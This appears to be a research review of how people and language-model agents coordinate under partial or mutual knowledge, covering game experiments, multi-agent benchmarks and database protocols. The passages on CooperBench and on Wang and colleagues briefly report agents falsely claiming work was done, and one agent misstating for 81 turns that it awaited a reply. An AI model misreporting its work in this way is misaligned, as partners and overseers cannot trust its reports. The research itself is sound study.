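A group's history mattered more than its information. When the guaranteed payoff was 20, groups that had already played with a payoff of 50 had cutoffs about 5 points lower than groups that began with 20. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that the earlier success gave people more trust in the group. This lends some support to Lederman's view that people coordinate by precedent.

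In a 2007 study, Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter also compared common with private information about payoffs. Heinemann and colleagues report that the study found no significant difference, and that both kinds of group converged on the equilibrium that global-game theory predicts. But in that game the equilibrium choice also guaranteed the best worst-case payoff, so someone who was merely cautious would have made it without thinking about anyone else's signal.

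Common knowledge made a large difference to butchers and bakers and almost none to speculators, probably because the private conditions were so different. A butcher with private knowledge didn't know whether the baker had heard the news. A speculator with a private number knew that everyone else had one too, and that none was more than 10 points from the truth. The butcher's position is like that of a delivery agent that has no information about whether its partner has read the log. The speculators' position is like that of two agents that have both measured the traffic with slightly different sensors. People seem to worry a good deal about whether a partner has the information at all, but very little about small differences in what each has been told.

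### The Canteen Dilemma

Lederman mentions some experiments, but published figures on how people's choices in the electronic mail game change with the number of confirmations are hard to find. The closest detailed test is Bolander and colleagues' Canteen Dilemma, a game that uses arrival times instead of confirmations.

Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they would like to meet in the canteen for coffee. Otherwise both should go to their offices. Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't tell whether the colleague came at 8:40, in time for coffee, or at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are in time, but also that a colleague who came at 8:50 would be unsure of it. Each ten minutes earlier adds a level of mutual knowledge, but no arrival time is early enough to make it common knowledge that both are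 in time.

Bolander and colleagues put 680 online participants into 340 pairs, gave each person $10, and deducted money in each of up to ten rounds. The deductions depended on where the two players went and how confident they said they were. At the highest confidence, each player lost 1 cent if both went to the canteen, 2 cents if both went to their offices, and $9.21 if they went to different places. Two players who always went to their offices would have kept $9.80 each. Participants kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 pairs finished all ten rounds with any money left.

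About half of the people who arrived at 8:50 went to the canteen, compared with about 90% of those who arrived at 8:40. The first level of mutual knowledge therefore changed behaviour sharply, while the further levels that came with even earlier arrival hardly changed it, although people's stated confidence rose gradually the earlier they arrived. Participants also did not learn to choose the safe option. After a failure they chose the canteen slightly less often, but this only moved the next failure to an earlier arrival time.

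Bolander and colleagues think that participants were under an illusion of common knowledge. When asked afterwards to name a time at which it would be safe to go to the canteen, fewer than 4% correctly answered that there was none. When asked about arriving at 8:10, 89% said it would be common knowledge that both were in time, but they would have known only that there was mutual knowledge of order 4. Bolander and colleagues concede that some participants may have been using "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

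The payoffs suggest another reason why people didn't change. The office isn't safe in this game, because someone who goes there while the colleague goes to the canteen gets the same penalty as the colleague. At the highest confidence, the canteen is the better choice if the colleague is at least about 50% likely to be there. Someone arriving at 8:40 faces a colleague who came at either 8:30 or 8:50. Nearly everyone went to the canteen at 8:30 and half did at 8:50, so the chance of meeting there was 70% or more and going was the right decision. For someone arriving at 8:50, the chance was close to one half, so the choice hardly mattered.

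Participants were therefore doing roughly the best they could against each other. They would have gained a great deal by all moving to their offices, but nobody could gain by doing so alone. The Canteen Dilemma therefore isn't a strict test of Rubinstein's result. With his payoffs, the induction leaves only the safe action, whereas here going to the canteen whenever one arrives before 9:00 is also an equilibrium, although much worse than always going to the office.

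Bolander and colleagues repeated the game with 12 students, using numbered cards instead of arrival times and reading the rules aloud so that everyone knew them. A pair now lost everything it had earned if there was a mismatch. Only about 20% took the risk with the card equivalent to 8:50, but more than 90% still took it with the card equivalent to 8:30. In interviews, only one student doubted from the start that any card was low enough to be safe.

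### Unseen moves in a known order

People also respond to the order of moves when they can't see the moves themselves. Russell Cooper and colleagues had pairs play a game in which both players wanted to coordinate but each preferred a different plan. When the second player knew that the first had already chosen, but not what, 70% chose the plan the other player preferred, compared with 35% when both chose at the same time. Rubinstein's *Experience from a Course in Game Theory* (1999) reports that only 44% did so in a class of students who were not playing for money.

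This is roughly what Penta and Zuazo-Garin's theorem predicts. In *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, Capra, Holt and Lin (2025) asked whether timing still matters when a game has only one equilibrium. "Virtual observability" is the idea that people treat an earlier move as if they had seen it.

One of the games was the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount, the lower claimant receives a bonus, and the higher claimant pays a penalty. Claims ran from 4 to 8 units, and the only equilibrium was for both players to claim 4. A first mover who imagined that the second mover could see the claim should choose 8, because the second mover would then undercut it only slightly. Instead, first movers claimed less than second movers, averaging 5.57 against 6.14, and 37% of them chose 4, compared with 15% of second movers. In the other game, where an investor decides how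 much to entrust to a partner, the order of moves made no significant difference.

Announcing who moves first may therefore help people choose between equilibria, but it doesn't make them more cooperative in general. Capra and colleagues suggest that moving first made players of the Traveler's Dilemma more strategically sophisticated, which in that game lowers the pair's potential earnings.

### How far people reason

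Other evidence suggests that thinking harder can make cooperation less likely. In *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game*, Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues (2019) found that 63% of players under time pressure took the risky, cooperative action, compared with 52% of those with no time limit.

Most people don't take reasoning about others' beliefs very far. In Rubinstein's class, students chose numbers from 1 to 99 and tried to hit two-thirds of the class average, rounded down. Someone who keeps asking what the others will choose, and what they think everyone else will choose, ends up at 1. About 20% of the students chose 1, but the winning number was 18. Heinemann and colleagues cite experiments in which people go no further than three levels of beliefs about beliefs.

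People may still trust a partner to take one obvious step. In another of Rubinstein's problems, a player could take 0 for certain or risk losing 100 to gain 5, a risk worth taking only if the player was more than about 95% sure of the gain. The gain depended only on the partner choosing an action that was clearly in the partner's own interest, and 80% of the students took the risk. No real money was at stake, so this probably overstates their trust, but it suggests that most of them had little doubt that their partner was rational.

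These results can't be applied to agents that reason further than people or stop at a different depth. Two programs that both worked out that only the offices were safe would keep $9.80 in the Canteen Dilemma, far more than people did. The same depth of reasoning would stop them from ever switching plans in the electronic mail game. A program that always went to its office would also do badly with a human partner, because the two would go to different places nearly every time the person arrived before 8:50.

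## Game experiments with language-model agents

Language models learn largely from human writing, so agents built on them might be as willing as people to take a joint risk with only one or two levels of mutual knowledge. No published experiment appears to test this directly, either by running the electronic mail game on language models or by adding levels of mutual knowledge one at a time. Existing experiments use stag hunts and matching games, and vary what agents see or what they know about their partners.

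### Reversed actions in a stag hunt

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, had groups of up to five copies of a model play a repeated stag hunt. A hare was worth 2, a successful stag hunt 4 and a failed one 0. The agents chose in turn, and each could read a transcript of everyone's earlier choices. For some "corrupted" agents, the simulator reversed every choice without telling anyone. If a corrupted agent chose stag, the transcript showed hare, along with a newly written reason for choosing it.

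In the main setting, the hunt needed three stag hunters out of five. It succeeded 97.2% of the time with one corrupted agent and 12.3% of the time with four. Most of this drop comes directly from the simulator reversing the corrupted agents' choices. If all five agents choose stag and the simulator reverses four of those choices, only one stag hunter is left. Based on the agents' original choices, the hunt would still have succeeded 77.8% of the time with four corrupted agents.

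The agents did respond to what they read. When the share of earlier reports showing stag was ten percentage points higher, an uncorrupted agent was about five percentage points more likely to choose stag. Liu and colleagues also compared 2,852 choices with a simple rule, which estimates from the transcript how likely the others are to join and chooses stag if that estimate is above the threshold set by the payoffs. Versions of the rule matched 83% to 85% of the choices, but only 62% of those made by the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B.

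Despite the paper's title, the agents faced unreliable partners more than unreliable messages. The simulator both carried out and reported the reversed choices, so the transcript accurately recorded the choices that counted. All the agents read the same transcript, so this was public monitoring rather than private logs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the effect of misleading messages would take another experiment, in which the transcript is false but the original choices stand. They also had no five-agent groups without corruption for comparison, and they instructed the agents to help the group coordinate.

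The payoffs also meant that even an agent with serious doubts about the others should have chosen stag. It needed at least two of the other four agents to join, and stag was worth choosing if the chance of this was at least 50%. If every number of other joiners from zero to four is equally likely, as in Morris and Shin's rule for global games, the chance is 60%.

### Messages that only some agents see

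*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) is the experiment that comes closest to varying what agents know about one another's observations. Four agents, each running a different model, played five rounds of a stag hunt. A hare was worth 3, and a stag was worth 10 to each agent if all four hunted it. Before each round, every agent sent the others a single word. In an earlier study that El Mir and colleagues build on, adding such a word raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%.

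El Mir and colleagues limited which words each agent could see. In some games they told the agents about the limits, and in others they didn't. The table shows how often all four agents hunted stag in 20 games of each kind.

| Words each agent sees | Agents know the limits | Agents don't know the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| Only a central agent's, who sees them all (star) | 0% | 80% |

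Losing the words did little harm by itself, but cooperation collapsed when the agents knew that some words were hidden. This suggests that the collapse came from uncertainty about what the others had said or seen. Under these payoffs, that uncertainty was a reason not to hunt stag, because hunting requires at least a 30% chance that all three others will join, and Morris and Shin's rule gives only 25%.

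But the prompts differed in other ways. Even when agents could see every word, the groups succeeded in 70% of rounds with one prompt and 100% with the other. The prompts that disclosed the limits gave the number of players and asked agents to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. The other prompts did neither. An agent in the undisclosed ring could therefore easily think that the group was smaller than it was and that everyone had agreed. It also couldn't see what the hidden player had done in earlier rounds.

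Agents in the undisclosed games resemble the people in the Canteen Dilemma, who treated a few levels of mutual knowledge as common knowledge. The agents' mistake did no harm as long as the players they couldn't see also hunted stag. Results also varied widely between models. In the disclosed ring, Llama 3.3 hunted stag 67% of the time and Qwen2.5 59%, compared with 8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 7% for Mixtral. When all four agents have to join, the hunt fails if even one model is too cautious to take part.

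The agents relied on each other's messages until they had a reason not to. In another set of games, El Mir and colleagues replaced one agent with a program that always sent "stag" and hunted hare. The other three hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. Over all five rounds, half of their choices were still stag, and these earned nothing.

Messages can also help agents recover from errors. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes agents playing 30 rounds in which noise makes the history of play unreliable. Without messages, one agent would return to cooperation just as the other retaliated, and then they would switch roles. In one game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One had announced that it was defecting this time but hoped they could both cooperate afterwards, and in round 18 they did. Though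 only a single game, this illustrates the advantage of stating an intention over leaving the partner to infer it from a noisy record.

### A store that agents don't know is shared

Agents can also use each other's work without knowing they have partners. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), four agents each received a short arithmetic task and access to a shared place to save notes. Their instructions didn't mention other agents.

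Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. For example, one agent might have to multiply the digit sum of 861298, which is 34, by a number that only the second agent could work out. That number was the digit sum of 659838, which is 39. Each agent typically saved its half in the store under the name used in the task, later found the other half there, and submitted the correct answer, 1,326.

Abrahamsson and colleagues count a run as coordinated if any agent reads an entry that another agent wrote. They note that this measure shows only that information passed between agents, not that either agent intended it or that the information was useful. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks happened to save their answers under the same name. One of them read the other's answer, 77, decided it was wrong, and submitted its own answer, 52, but the run still counts as coordinated.

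A stricter measure is whether the two agents that needed each other both submitted the correct answer. With the shared store, they did in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in a second, independently built version. When each agent had a private store instead and nothing else changed, they were never both correct.

Whether agents found each other's entries depended heavily on an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. With it, GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries in all 50 runs. Without it, they did so in 1 of 50, in both versions of the experiment, because they looked at the workspace at the start, when it was empty, and had no reason to look again.

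This kind of cooperation doesn't need common knowledge, or even mutual knowledge, because it involves no risk. Saving a result takes an agent only one step, and reading a useful number benefits an agent whatever the others do. The agents are like Skyrms's rowers who sit one behind the other. If an agent had to take an action that would leave it worse off unless its partner had also read the store, passing on information equally well would not be enough.

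### Copies that cannot communicate

Two copies of one model may be able to predict each other without exchanging messages. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in games played only once. Each agent knew that the others were running the same model, which is much less information than in a program equilibrium, where programs can read each other's code. The researchers ran about 53,000 games and rotated the action labels so that a preference for the first-listed option would not look like coordination.

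Scores range from −1 for the worst possible joint payoff to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. If two delivery agents earned an average of 0.8 each in the changed state, where a joint switch is worth 1 and keeping the old plan is worth 0, they would score 0.8. In a stag hunt, the worst symmetric equilibrium is no better than everyone playing safe. Scoring above 0 is therefore a modest achievement in games that also have better equilibria.

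The two strongest models did well in most two-player games. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types, but between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma and two other games where the players' interests partly conflict. The small models Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B also did well in the stag hunt, scoring 0.7 to 0.9.

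Identical agents are at a disadvantage when they need to act differently. In games that reward players for choosing different actions, several small models scored below −0.5, because two copies that reason in the same way tend to make the same choice, and the games included no cue for which copy should take which action.

Results were much worse in games between two teams of two or three agents each. With three actions to choose from, most models scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. The score of Gemma 4 E4B, one of the two best models, fell from 0.13 to −0.12 in the coordination game when the number of actions rose from two to three. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost. The remaining 11 had at most 14 billion parameters, so these results don't show that frontier models would fail in teams.

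### Failures to share a convention

Agents can fail to coordinate even when neither is missing any information. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, had models write programs for a game in which two players must choose the same lever. One lever paid the most, 1.01, and another had a big red arrow on it. Both programs had the complete rules, but some models chose the higher payoff and others chose the arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs. Making the payoffs common knowledge would not help here, because the agents have two reasonable ways to choose and no agreement about which to use.

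In a second game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one costs them 10. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off as a free signal, or she can pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. (Either player can also end the game for a small reward.)

Removing the wall guarantees the pair 5. If Bob guesses, signalling earns them 5 more than that when he reads the signal correctly and 15 less when he doesn't. Alice should therefore signal only if she is at least 75% sure that he will. Since the players have never agreed on what the light means, she should remove the wall.

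Most pairs of different models scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, and this worked when it played with copies of itself. But in one game GPT-5.2 interpreted the light as naturally meaning "dog". Three other models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so their signal meant nothing. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did better than most of the larger models because they removed the wall.

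The models' choices also depended on wording that should have made no difference. When Hayler and colleagues renamed the signals "red light" and "blue light", GPT models removed the wall more often, while the two smaller models removed it less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end it early.

When each player was told that its partner was an identical instance of the same model in a different role, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It relied on the light instead, but turned it on for both animals. Being told that its partner was a copy seems to have made it assume a convention that didn't exist.

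This need not conflict with the success of copies in Sinishaw and colleagues' games, because the tasks differ. Two copies that have to pick the same action face the same question, so they can match by answering it the same way. Alice has to choose a signal and Bob has to interpret it, so their answers fit together only if the model consistently uses the same code in both roles.

Hayler and colleagues found that giving all the agents the same written principles partly fixed the problem. When one version told agents to avoid any signal that could be swapped for an equally good one, they consistently removed the wall. The principles reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. They also made some agents too cautious, keeping them to the safe option in games where they could have established a convention as they played.

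Shared conventions can also come from culture. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with about 50 people who had answered multiple-choice questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Depending on the instructions, players picked any answer, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to match the partner. The researchers ran each question 90 times per model and measured how often two randomly chosen players gave the same answer.

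Models matched each other more often than people did when told only to pick an answer. But people told to pick had no reason to match anyone, so this shows that the models' answers vary less, not that the models coordinate better. When asked to guess or match another's answer, models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people could draw on shared culture while models tended to choose the most central option.

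Longer reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then took the first option in a randomly ordered list. Asking models for the option most culturally relevant to humans worked much better, bringing them up to or above the human level in both sets of questions. Models from the same family also matched each other more often than models from different families.

### Failures to reason about beliefs

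Failures that come purely from misjudging what a partner knows are harder to find. Hayler and colleagues say their animal game cannot distinguish such failures from a failure to notice that no convention exists. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating these misjudgments by changing what each player knows about the other and telling both players about the change.

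Two copies of a model play a tailor and a surgeon, and must choose the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If each knows the other's profession, the best choice is "stitches", which suits both professions. If the tailor knows that its partner is a surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, both should choose "scalpel". If neither knows anything about the other, "bicycle" is the only word that isn't tied to a profession.

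Rocca and colleagues ran 90 games with each of 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions, but it had also written the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage. In the second condition, most other models succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time, compared with about 6% for random choice. The error was usually made by the player that knew more, which chose the word for its own profession or the shared word, apparently without accounting for the fact that its partner couldn't know its profession.

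The third condition was the hardest. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was prompted to think about what the other player knew. With that prompt, most models succeeded 10% to 30% of the time, and without it nearly all failed. These failures are harder to classify, because a player might understand that neither knows the other's profession and still not see "bicycle" as the obvious choice. Rocca and colleagues found many games in which both players described each other's knowledge correctly but still chose different words. They have not yet tested people on the game.

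Questions about stories avoid the problem of conventions because each has a correct answer. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) finds that many existing tests of nested beliefs have shortcuts that let a model answer without following every level. On new questions without such shortcuts, the average accuracy of four frontier models fell from 73.5% for one level of belief to 20.0% for four, and people struggled too. Compared with strong prompts, a new method improved accuracy by 22 percentage points on four levels and 38.5 on five.

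These results don't show what models would do in the electronic mail game. An agent that loses track after a few levels might switch plans after a few confirmations, as Strzalecki's limited reasoners can. But an agent could also work through Rubinstein's induction one step at a time, without keeping track of a long chain of beliefs, or recognise the game and repeat his published answer. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a way to detect common knowledge as it emerges among language-model agents, and notes that AI research rarely makes the concept testable. An experiment like the Canteen Dilemma, in which arrival times set the level of mutual knowledge, would be easy to run on models.

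### Which models the experiments tested

| Study | Main models | Newer models or other additions |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, ERNIE 5.0, Llama 3.1 8B | None |
| El Mir and colleagues | Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in repeat experiments |
| Abrahamsson and colleagues | Nine models from three providers, including GPT-6 Astra | None |
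| Sinishaw and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and 11 small open-weight models | None |
| Hayler and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the animal game |
| Aharon and colleagues | Llama 3 to 3.3, Qwen 2 and 2.5, GPT-oss | GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro |
| Rocca and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 3 and 4, four other open-weight models | None |

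Only the shared-memory experiment includes a GPT-6 model, and its agents don't have to take a joint risk. The disclosure experiment relies mostly on models from 2024, so the drop it measured, from 70% to 5% or less, may not carry over to current ones. Newer models don't reliably coordinate better. In the animal game, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, although Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned for longer.

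## Message faults, unequal logs and private context in working agent systems

In a game, the experimenter decides what each agent sees. When agents do real work, a message may go missing or lose part of its content, and much of what each agent knows stays in its own context. Researchers have started to deliberately introduce such faults and to divide tasks so that no agent has all the information.

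### Injecting faults between agents

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), reports an experiment on faulty messages in teams of agents. Across 29,000 runs, 21% of failures gave no immediate signal. Under message faults, a "flat" team still completed 53% of its tasks, while sequential and hierarchical teams completed about 3%. The experiment's design explains most of this gap.

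Zhou and colleagues tested the teams on 100 tasks, including web shopping and software repair, using DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models. In the sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. In the hierarchical team, one supervisor instructs the worker and judges its evidence. The flat team works like the sequential team, except that a second copy of the worker's evidence goes straight to the deciding agent.

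A program between the agents then interfered with a chosen message. The main experiment used six faults. In one, the program deleted the instruction to the worker. In the other five, it deleted the worker's evidence, delayed it past a deadline, replaced it with an old version, altered it, or shortened it but left it readable. The flat team's second copy of the evidence bypassed the program, so those five faults did not affect that copy.

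When the evidence disappeared altogether, the flat team's success rate was 66.5 percentage points above the sequential team's. When the evidence was lost before the worker had any to copy, the difference was below 0.7 points. In a follow-up that applied the fault to every route the evidence could take, the flat team failed in all 18 runs. The 53% therefore measures the benefit of a spare route more than the benefit of a flat organisation.

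The 3% is also less alarming than it looks, because these teams did not resend lost messages. In a smaller test, Zhou and colleagues added resending and a duplicate filter, which raised success from 0% to 100% in runs where messages were lost or duplicated. Changing the language model helped much less, turning at most 4.5% of failed runs into successes, compared with 19% to 27% for switching to the flat team.

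Some teams recovered from a loss because they got another chance to get the same information. In 110 runs of website administration tasks, a tool result went missing on its way back to the team. A later message brought another table of results in 82 of those runs, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The 28 runs without such a message all failed.

Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 21% were silent, but the share varied greatly with the fault. None was silent when evidence was lost or late, because an agent that expects a message can notice its absence. When evidence arrived readable but incomplete, 76% were silent. The spare route hardly reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones. Some silent failures involved inadequate documentation rather than a wrong answer. In one run, the team's answer was right, but three required pieces of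 evidence were missing.

### Missing facts

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, present HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks based on a test from social psychology. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails up a hill, which makes the hill look like a poor choice. Each agent also has information that the others lack. One knows that the river is almost level with the bridge to the western city, another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water, and the other two each know half of the reason to avoid the tunnel to the eastern town. If the agents pool these facts, they can see that the hill is the right choice. Nobody tells them that their information differs.

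Across 15 models, agents in groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. On three of the tasks, people were also right less often after a group discussion (38.5%) than when they had all the facts from the start (60.4%).

Li and colleagues tested whether agents fail because they lack facts or because they don't know that others have facts they lack. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were 20% to 24% accurate with prompts that only encouraged cooperation, 37% when told that their information differed, and 47% when told to share everything. On 18 tasks, putting all of an agent's facts into its first message raised accuracy from 4% to 93%. The agents could use the facts once they had them, but knowing that others had different facts was not enough to get all the facts shared. Accuracy reached 80% with a short routine in which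 each agent twice shared one or two facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, then voted.

*Silo-Bench* (2026) reports the opposite weakness in 1,620 experiments, where agents actively exchanged information but failed to combine it. The two results may be compatible, since an agent in the evacuation task only has to add three facts to its own, while the hardest Silo-Bench tasks are so complex that the overhead of coordinating cancels the gains from working in parallel.

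HiddenBench doesn't require common knowledge, because an agent with all the facts can choose correctly whatever the others do. Writing software together is more demanding, because one agent's work may be useless if it doesn't fit the other's.

### Missing knowledge of what others are doing

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, gave two agents different features to add to the same program. Each agent worked in its own copy and saw only its own assignment. The agents could message each other, and each message appeared in the partner's prompt at its next step, so lost messages caused none of the failures. Agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half the rate of a single agent adding both features.

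Messages reduced clashes between the agents' edits but made no significant difference to success. One pair agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values the code should use.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained its plan, and the other received the explanation but worked as though the plan didn't exist. In 32% an agent broke a promise, and in 26% communication broke down, for example because a question went unanswered.

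The broken promises show how private context makes trust difficult. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had done so. The check was missing, but the agent's partner couldn't tell because it couldn't see that agent's copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the actual code into their messages so that their partners have something to inspect.

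*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose developers may not know about each other. One developer might ask for sorting that ignores capitalization and another for descending order, and both requests change the same line. One agent running Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests 62% of the time, while two agents unaware of each other did so 16% of the time.

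Telling an agent that it had a partner did not help significantly. Giving the agents a shared file or a message store recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually wrote about the right things, but they often read messages late or never, or agreed on a design and then ignored it. They did better when they took turns, with the second agent starting from the first one's finished code, and succeeded about half the time that way.

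| Test | One agent with all the information | Information split between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, average of 15 models | 80.7% | 30.1% |
| Khatua and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 50% | 25% |
| Mediratta and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8, conflicting requests | 62% | 16% |
| Mediratta and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8, shared interface | 86% | 57% |

None of these results comes from the strongest models now available, and pairs don't inevitably do worse than single agents. *Relic* (2026) reports that pairs of agents running Claude Opus 4.6 solved 13 of 47 CooperBench tasks under the original arrangement, while a single agent solved 26. When the pairs were organised differently, they solved 28 with the same model.

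An agent may also keep its own strategy private. In *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), each agent can talk only to its neighbours in a network, in synchronised rounds with no lost messages. In one task, every agent must join a different group from all its neighbours. Some agents chose a strategy at the start and followed it throughout without telling their neighbours. Others agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the grouping task 62% of the time, but it succeeded 99% of the time when all the agents had to name the same number, 0 or 1. As in the one-shot games between copies of a model, agents found it easier to make the same choice than to make different ones. On networks of 100 agents, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored close to zero on every task.

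### What failure taxonomies count

These benchmarks create the difficulties they measure, so they can't show how common such failures are elsewhere. The best-known attempt to count failures is MAST, a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues (2025). *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) says MAST is based on more than 1,600 recorded runs and has 14 kinds of failure in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports each category's share of failures from an analysis of over 200 runs: 42% for poor specification, 37% for misalignment between agents and 21% for poor verification.

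Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute 79% of failures to "specification and coordination", but more than half of those are specification failures, such as an ambiguous task description. Few failures come simply from one agent not telling another something. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same taxonomy, puts withheld information at 0.8% and ignored input from another agent at 1.9%.

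Those low figures don't show that private context is harmless. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST's runs came from systems whose agents share a workspace and take orders from one central agent. The paper's taxonomy covers agents that have private information and work for different people. It includes failures that MAST lacks, such as an agent never discovering that another has an ability it needs.

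### Acknowledgements, atomic commit and replicated logs

Database engineers have dealt with lost messages and diverging records for decades. Each of their tools guarantees something weaker than common knowledge, but the weaker guarantee is often enough.

The simplest tool is an acknowledgement. If A resends a message until B acknowledges it, B will almost certainly receive it eventually. But if the acknowledgement is lost, A will resend a request that B has already carried out. Engineers prevent this with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets B recognise a repeated request and ignore it. A language model may reword a request when it retries, so a key computed from the wording would no longer match. The surrounding software should therefore create the key once and reuse it. Wang and colleagues cite one benchmark in which plain retries after a lost acknowledgement duplicated the effect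 in 53% of trials. In another, a key on every request to change data cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that needed an acknowledgement. It had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for Turner to reply. Two of its observations contained evidence of the mistake, but it never acted on them.

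Atomic commit goes further by ensuring that agents either all make a change or all abandon it. In the common two-phase version, a coordinator asks A and B whether they can switch plans. An agent that answers yes must then obey the coordinator's decision. If both say yes, the coordinator records the decision to switch and sends it to them. A and B can't end up with opposite decisions, but one may hear much later than the other. If the coordinator disappears after the vote, both may have to wait until it returns. A database can lock a half-finished change so that nobody sees it, but agents can't do this with delivery vans already on the road, so an agent that switches an hour before the other still loses money.

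Replicated logs deal with unequal records by keeping copies on several servers and treating an entry as final once most of them have stored it. Any two majorities overlap, so a server that takes over later can find every final entry. All readers then get the same entries in the same order, and their copies can differ only in how far each has read. Wang and colleagues cite a classic theorem that, if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one machine may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the others ever agree. Practical systems rely on delays eventually becoming reasonable.

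### A log that one agent reads late

Suppose A and B share such a log, and the vans leave at 14:00. A always checks the log, but B reads it only between jobs. As before, each agent gains 1 if both switch, and an agent that switches alone loses 2.

| Time | Event | What the reader learns | Order of mutual knowledge | What becomes safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | A posts entry 1, "the roads have changed" | – | 0 | Nothing that relies on B |
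| 13:40 | B reads entry 1 and posts entry 2 to confirm | The roads have changed, and A knows | 1 | B can avoid closed roads on errands of its own |
| 13:50 | A reads entry 2 and posts entry 3 to confirm | B knows about the roads | 2 | A can stop phoning B with warnings |
| 13:58 | B reads entry 3 | A knows that B knows | 3 | B can close the phone line |

Whether a joint switch at 14:00 is safe depends on the rule the agents follow. Suppose A switches once it has posted entry 1, and B switches once it has read that entry. From 13:40 on, B is safe because it knows that A will switch, but A risks switching alone if B's job runs until 14:10. If A instead waits for entry 2, A is safe but B is not, because B can't tell whether A has looked at the log again. Each further confirmation passes the risk to the other agent without removing it. Under the first rule, the risk is worth taking for A if B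 reads the log in time at least two-thirds of the time.

Having B read the log reliably is more useful than adding entries. Suppose B's software checks the log every half-hour, whatever B is doing, and entry 1 reads "switch at 14:00". Both agents know that B will have read it by 13:30. If their clocks agree exactly, they have common knowledge by 14:00 and can switch together without confirmations. If their clocks differ slightly, they will switch at slightly different times.

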